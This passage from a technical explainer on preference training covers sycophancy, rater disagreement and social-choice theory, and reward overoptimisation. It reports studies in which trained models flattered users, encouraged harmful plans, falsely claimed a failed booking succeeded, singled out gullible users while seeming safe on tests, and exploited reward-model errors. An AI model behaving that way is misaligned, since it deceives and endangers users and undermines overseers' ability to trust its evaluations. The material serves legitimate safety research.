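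The reward models' preference for agreement may partly reflect style. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers and did not control for length or an encouraging tone, both of which can affect a reward. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer. If those prompts were counted, some of the agreement that the reward models favoured was correct. The three reward models are also small and older than the leading ones, so 30% to 40% is a poor guide to the reward signals used in current commercial assistants.

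### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. To stop training from increasing agreement on a prompt, the penalty has to be

penalty = beta × log(average multiplier of agreeing answers / average multiplier of corrections)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the example with a gap equal to beta, the penalty also equals beta, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. Where the reward already favours correction there is no penalty, and training stays free to reduce sycophancy. Of all the policies that meet the condition, the penalised one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. In that sense the method gives up as little as possible of what the training was for.

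Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This single penalty keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. Both penalties stop sycophancy from growing but don't remove what the reference policy already had.

The harder requirement is an agreement detector that works during training. It has to identify a user's false belief, even if the user only implies it through the framing of a question, and distinguish a neutral answer from soft endorsement. A policy can exploit any errors, raising its penalised reward by agreeing in ways that the detector misses.

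The paper proves that the penalty is the smallest that works but does not train a policy with it. Shapira and colleagues cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. Nobody has yet shown how much more helpfulness the minimal penalty would preserve than a cruder one.

### Training directly on users' ratings

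Developers have become increasingly interested in training on ratings from users, who have their own opinions and a stake in the conversation, whereas hired raters have instructions and no stake. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model that had already had safety training. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models produced the ratings, and the researchers trained the model on the results.

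Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or steal rated supportive replies highly, and the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error message the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something risky such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. On political questions, it came to endorse even extreme views.

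Not every user rewards that kind of answer, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in the first group were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded validation, while those in the second were independent and rewarded sound advice. The model could tell the groups apart from hints in the users' background. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with those users.

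The safeguards did little. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

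Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm and wrote the signs of gullibility into their backgrounds. They call the advice setting unrealistic because a user who chose the risky action always had a good experience and rated the model highly. The experiments are therefore evidence about how training on exploitable feedback affects models, but they don't measure how many real users give such feedback.

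### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case reached real users a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

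The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A shift in weights could make a model more agreeable without any change in the reward signals themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer and the thumbs reward scores it 1 point below. With weights of 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, the correction's combined reward is 0.2 higher than the agreeing answer's. Swapping the weights makes it 0.2 lower. If the policy starts at 30% agreement and beta is 0.2, training lowers agreement to 14% with the original weights and raises it to 54% with the swapped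 ones.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they shared some of the new reward's weakness, in that a flattering model does well on both if users reward flattery.

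In its account, OpenAI says that it added the thumbs signal, that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and that testing failed to catch this. It is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the signal caused.

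OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

### How much comes from preference training?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation that sycophancy comes from people's preferences. In the study, a language model graded nearly 42,000 examples from three human preference datasets on how strongly each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. People preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of HH-RLHF examples and the less validating one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

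Much of this preference is for agreeing with users when they are right. On valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. On invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the high figure there fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

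Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for validating answers weak, but optimisation can amplify it. In HH-RLHF pairs where one answer was more validating than the other, the more validating answer won 59% of the time. If validation alone caused those wins, the reward gap would be 0.35, and training with a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more validating answer by about 35. The gap due to validation is probably smaller, since the winning answers had other merits.

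A second challenge comes from models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on the copies from three open model families. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers:

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
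| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
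| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The largest later rise came from training with verifiable rewards, which increased Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

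These results are evidence against the idea that preference tuning always makes a model more sycophantic. They are consistent with the theorem, under which training can increase or decrease agreement. They are weak evidence about the effect of human approval, at least for Olmo 3, because human raters had little part in its preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that models already trained on preferences wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so preference training may have had an influence at that earlier stage. They also found that, in all three families, the preferred answers showed more of a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy than the rejected answers did.

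Sycophancy may also be more than one behaviour, with more than one origin. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted more for a professor's claim than for an unreliable person's. When the user merely objected, base models largely kept their answers, but every model with further training dropped its answer more often than its base model did.

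This seems to conflict with the first rows of the table, where base models often abandoned correct answers. The difference may be due to the type of objection. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used objections that escalated to arguments and citations, while the objection here gave no reason.

Replacing human raters does not guarantee an improvement, though Shapira and colleagues suggest it as one way to avoid inheriting the raters' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause trouble, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

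Among the newest commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 in Anthropic's own automated audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports these scores and roughly 4,000 test investigations per model. The audit counts unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so a low score may not reflect how a model responds when a user pushes back.

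Information about the user can also increase flattery. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when the conversation came from somebody else, while a long stretch of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly.

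## What does a single reward do when people disagree?

A user who believes that muscle turns into fat and a rater who knows better may choose different answers to the same question. A standard preference dataset records both choices but not who made them, and the reward model has to give each answer a single score. Whether this is harmful depends on why the two people disagreed.

### Why raters disagree

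Raters may disagree about which of two answers is better for at least four reasons. One of them may have missed a mistake. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that each answer suits a different reading. The raters may apply the criterion differently, as when they disagree about what "helpful" means. Or they may understand the task the same way but hold different values. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Clearer instructions would not make the two groups prefer the same answer about that policy.

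Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common such splits are. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had been published with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers from 1 to 5 in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

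The researchers then sorted samples of the divided pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which reading of an ambiguous prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
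| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Errors played a part in only a minority of the splits, so a developer who treats all disagreement as noise will usually be wrong. The mix of categories also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, which helps explain why its raters disagreed so much about refusals. The categories describe how the answers differed, but they don't always show why a rater chose one. Someone who picks the shorter answer may like brevity, or may think that "helpful" means quick to use.

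Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model should give a narrower score gap to a pair that divides raters than to one on which they all agree. Zhang and colleagues found that actual reward models learn which answer tends to win but not how much raters disagree about it. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset and tried to identify the divided pairs by the size of the gap. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the gap scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label did not help.

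### Acceptable answers that lose

Picking one best answer can also hide that people found others acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge model answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. The answer in the third position came top on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

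The paper's opening example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on what the person asking means.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some reflect coherent local or cultural perspectives.

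The study did not train a reward model either. A reward model could give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores, and with a large enough beta the policy would keep producing both. Rating scales without a tie option make this less likely.

### What pooled comparisons reward

Suppose an answer gives 60% of people a gain of 1 and the other 40% a loss of 10, compared with a neutral alternative. If everyone chooses what is better for them, the answer wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than the alternative. Yet its average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4. With a beta of 0.1, a policy that starts out giving both answers equally often would end up giving the harmful one 98% of the time.

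More comparisons of this kind would not correct the mistake. If the 60% gained 10 and the 40% lost 1, the average effect would be +5.6, but the choices would be the same.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company runs a chatbot for college applicants and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of their chance to afford college.

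Pooling can also override a majority. Suppose that 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and that the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, but B has the highest average win rate. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A.

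The average in the last column is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count whenever hidden context affects the choices. Hidden context is anything that influences a rater but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or the criterion they applied. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

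The proof uses the fact that the Bradley-Terry fit makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which also explained its behaviour with cycles. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against the same rivals, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

The Borda order is often a good one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. It can be a poor one when some answers affect people much more unequally than others, as the advice about the grant does.

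Even in the example with three answers, B is a defensible winner, because 40 raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes. Such a compromise may suit an assistant that gives everyone the same reply, but critics of the Borda rule point out that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

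Small decisions about the data can change which candidate wins. Many developers take the majority label for each pair before training, a step that resembles data cleaning. In the example, this step decides between the 60 raters and the 40 by putting A first, because A wins both of its majority contests. Halpern and colleagues identify the resulting method as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of such contests they win.

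Which answers raters compare matters just as much. If they had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. Adding C puts B on top, even though nobody ranks C first and C could be just B with a typo. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes while developers collect the data. It can easily produce several near-copies of one answer and only one version of another.

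Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It works if people judge nearly identical answers nearly alike, but they may not do so when one answer contains a typo. The developer also still has to choose how to measure similarity.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 who favour A falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win with 60%. A hired rater may have little reason to do this, but users with a political cause might.

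### When the score goes against everyone

Real reward models compute scores from features that many answers share, so they cannot score each answer independently. This creates another kind of failure. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that add up fixed features with learned weights, as the last layer of a real reward model does.

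Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses can violate two requirements from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the scores follow it.

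A small example shows how a preference that everyone shares can disappear. Suppose that answers A, B and C have 2, 1.2 and 0 units of detail, and that only A and B are accurate. Every rater values accuracy, but 70% also like detail and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 30% dislike detail so strongly that they rank them C, B, A.

If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores are 1.15 for A, 0.58 for B and 0 for C. A weighted sum can produce these scores only if detail has a weight of 0.72 and accuracy has a weight of −0.29. This reward model therefore scores a new inaccurate answer higher than an accurate one that is equally detailed.

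Ge and colleagues prove that this failure can occur even when the training data include the pair on which everyone agrees. Adding pairs that differ only in accuracy might therefore solve the problem here, but not in every case. Taking majority labels first doesn't solve it either, because any rule for this kind of reward model that uses only majority preferences can also violate Pareto optimality.

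The proofs construct worst cases, so they do not show how often the failure happens in practice. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work showed the failure can also occur in richer reward models.

Ge and colleagues designed a better rule that meets both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for suitable weights. Any solution to its stricter version meets both requirements and two others. One of these is that an answer that beats every rival in a majority vote must rank first.

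### How much average benefit is at stake

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much worse off people could be on average. They assume that every answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula. The sharpness s measures how closely choices follow benefit. Someone who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one with probability sigmoid(s).

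The distortion of a method is the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit under the method's own policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get half of what they could have had. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee less than

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

If nothing holds the policy close to the reference policy, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number:

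| s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. When people waver between two answers, that suggests the difference matters little to them, but when they always pick the better one, we can't tell how much better it is.

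Keeping the policy close to the reference policy can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with s. The proof uses three answers, including a popular one that the reference policy almost never gives. Raters mostly compare the other two answers with the popular one. The reward model fits these frequent comparisons and ranks the other two in the wrong order. Since the policy cannot move far enough from the reference policy to give the popular answer, it ends up giving the worse of the other two.

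Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss arises because the answers raters compared differ in distribution from those the reference policy gives. When the two distributions match and the developer limits extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Haghtalab co-authored both papers.

According to a plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, such a model is nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. This claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because even the best guarantee gets worse as s grows. Even so, comparisons of the reference policy's own answers are safer to use than a public dataset of other models' answers.

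### Alternatives to one pooled score

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep information that a pooled score loses:

| Approach | What it optimises | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | The average score, or a cautious value such as a low percentile | Comparisons, preferably several graded ones per pair |
| Reward per group | The result for the worst-off group | Known groups, or enough data to infer them |
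| Personal reward | Each user's own score | Several judgements from each user |
| Nash learning | The chance of winning a vote against any rival policy | Pairwise comparisons |

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a mean and a variance instead of a single score. To predict the chance that answer A beats answer B, the model divides the gap between their means by the combined spread of their scores, then converts the result to a probability using a normal curve. The team tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness half, 77% on the harmlessness half, and 53% on the two together. The drop showed that the combined data mixed two criteria, even though the criteria were not labelled. Penalising answers with uncertain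 scores also made the reward model favour jailbroken answers less often.

The spread of scores is hard to estimate from a single pair of answers, because a 60% win rate fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used the strength of preferences. Their model counts a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. If two answers have equal mean scores and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong preferences, split evenly between the two answers.

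On MultiPref, this model predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary one (66.4% against 66.3%) and detected divided pairs better (0.62 against 0.46). On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the whole spread of ratings scored 0.65 on detection but lost about two points of accuracy. Detection at these levels is still far from reliable. Predicting a distribution also leaves the developer to decide whose view should prevail.

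*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward for each group of users and trains the policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose that 90% of users value answer X at 10 and answer Y at 6, while the other 10% value X at 0 and Y at 5. X has a higher average than Y (9.0 against 5.9), but the worst-off group gets 5 from Y and 0 from X, so the policy is trained to prefer Y. Whether protecting the minority is worth the loss to the majority is a moral question.

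The method also requires comparing scores between groups. But pairwise comparisons do not determine the zero point of each group's scores, and moving it could change which group counts as worst off. A developer therefore has to choose a baseline first, for example by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy, and put the groups' scores on a common scale.

A product that knows something about its users can give them different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers. Each user gets a benefit of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any fixed mixture of the answers gives an average benefit of 0.5, while a policy that recognises the types can give everyone a benefit of 1.

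The method learns one policy for many overlapping groups from a single comparison per user. The developer must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Roughly speaking, that group got 93% of the benefit of its own best fixed choice instead of 78%. The other test used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question, so there is little evidence about real assistants. If the groups are unrelated to people's tastes, the worst-case guarantee is no better than with a single policy for everyone.

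Learning about individual raters takes more than one judgement from each. If half choose A and half choose B, they may all be indifferent, or they may be two camps with strong opposing views. A second question can separate these cases, because indifferent people will often switch and committed people will not. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater in a population and how common each type is. A developer could then aim for goals other than the highest average, such as broad appeal.

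PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known public dataset for studying such differences. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and records which ratings came from the same person. That is an average of 20 people per country, which is too few to fit a reliable reward for most nationalities. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so when two people gave different scores, they had usually judged different answers.

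More recent datasets have other limits. PluriHarms has 100 people's ratings of the same prompts but covers only harmfulness. The Malaysian study has three people's views of each answer but only 20 participants. None of these datasets combines many people, many topics and repeated judgements of the same answers. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier work on personal and other pluralistic rewards had relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequency the researchers chose. A method that succeeds in such tests can recover a pattern someone has put into the data, which is easier than learning what a real person wants.

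**Votes between policies.** Nash learning from human feedback compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. It looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a vote between one answer from each. In practice, developers train the policy against versions of itself.

If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, Nash learning always gives A in the example with 60 and 40 raters, because A beats both other answers. When the three answers beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the best guarantee in the table above, even when the policy must stay close to the reference policy.

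Nash learning does not protect the 40% who lose 10, because the harmful answer wins 60% of the votes and is therefore chosen every time. The guarantee doesn't help because it relies on people wavering when little is at stake, and nobody wavers in this example. If nothing restrains the policy, Nash learning also gives all the probability to an answer that wins only 51% of the votes. Ordinary RLHF with a beta of 1, starting from an even split, would give that answer 51%.

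### Whether to follow the disagreement

All of these methods assume that recorded disagreement reflects different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all. If two raters understand "helpful" differently, separate rewards would preserve a misunderstanding that better instructions could clear up. If a rater has no stable preference, a personal reward will fit noise.

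They don't require perfect consistency. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, as long as their choices don't vary with irrelevant features such as the wording or order of the answers.

The shares that Zhang and colleagues found do not answer this objection, because their categories show that most splits involve something people could reasonably disagree about, but not that the same rater would make the same choice again. A developer could test raters' consistency by including pairs that divided them among the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Splits that persist with clear instructions are the best candidates for separate rewards. If an ambiguous prompt caused the split, the policy could instead ask the user what they meant.

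Even a stable preference may rest on a mistake, and other raters' votes can then limit its effect on the model. Suppose that 10% of raters believe that muscle turns into fat and prefer an answer that agrees, while 90% prefer a correction. The correction's pooled reward is then 2.2 points higher. With a beta of 1, a policy that began by agreeing 30% of the time would end up agreeing about 5% of the time.

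Now suppose a believer has a personal reward, learned from choices that favoured agreement nine times out of ten. The policy would agree with that user 79% of the time. This is consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that user profiles increase inappropriate agreement, although those profiles were in the prompt rather than the reward.

A developer could limit this risk by using a shared reward for factual accuracy and personalising only length, format and technical level, which account for much of the disagreement in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. It is harder to decide whether moral and political questions should have a shared or personalised reward, because people often disagree about whether someone with a different view is mistaken.

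## How does a model come to exploit the reward it is trained on?

A reward model would make mistakes even if its raters were unbiased and always agreed, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Its scores are most reliable for outputs like those in its training data. Policy training steers the model toward outputs with high scores, and a score can be high because the output is good or because the reward model overrates it.

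### How optimisation finds the mistakes

Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's score for each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 points on average, or about 3.2 points if the policy writes 1,000 answers. Writing more answers raises the top score without improving quality.

If the answers also differ in quality, selection brings some real improvement. When true quality and the errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any rise in the score is real, so more optimisation always helps.

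Quality falls only if the errors are larger for some bad outputs. Even if these errors are too rare to matter under weak optimisation, they can dominate under strong optimisation. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a rambling text that no rater saw, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-16 returns a rambling answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

A reward model that has learned to favour length can fail in this way, because the policy can write answers longer than any in the training data, beyond the point at which extra length helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report having seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They treat this as an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes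 a target.

### The curves of 2022

Tracking true quality throughout training would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. They had the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they treated as the "gold" standard, label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

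The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and the starting policy's reward is set to 0. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it.

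The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls more gently.

For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-16 therefore costs 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). With illustrative constants of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the formulas give:

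| N | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, going from 16 samples to 1,400 takes almost 90 times the computation and increases the gain by 27%. Drawing more than 1,400 samples makes the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. As reward models grew, b shrank smoothly, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four passes through the same data brought no improvement over one pass, but four times as much data helped substantially.

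A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two scores was similar for both. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a reward. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

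These curves measure how far a small reward model departs from a larger one of the same family. They don't measure the larger model's errors in predicting what people want, including any biases it learned from raters. The two models may share some of these errors, which the gold score would not show. True quality could therefore peak earlier than the curves suggest.

### What later studies confirm and revise

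The same rise and fall appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse, so policies evidently have shortcuts other than padding their answers.

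The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and that quality can start to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation sigma, and prove that no policy can improve average quality by more than

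sigma × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

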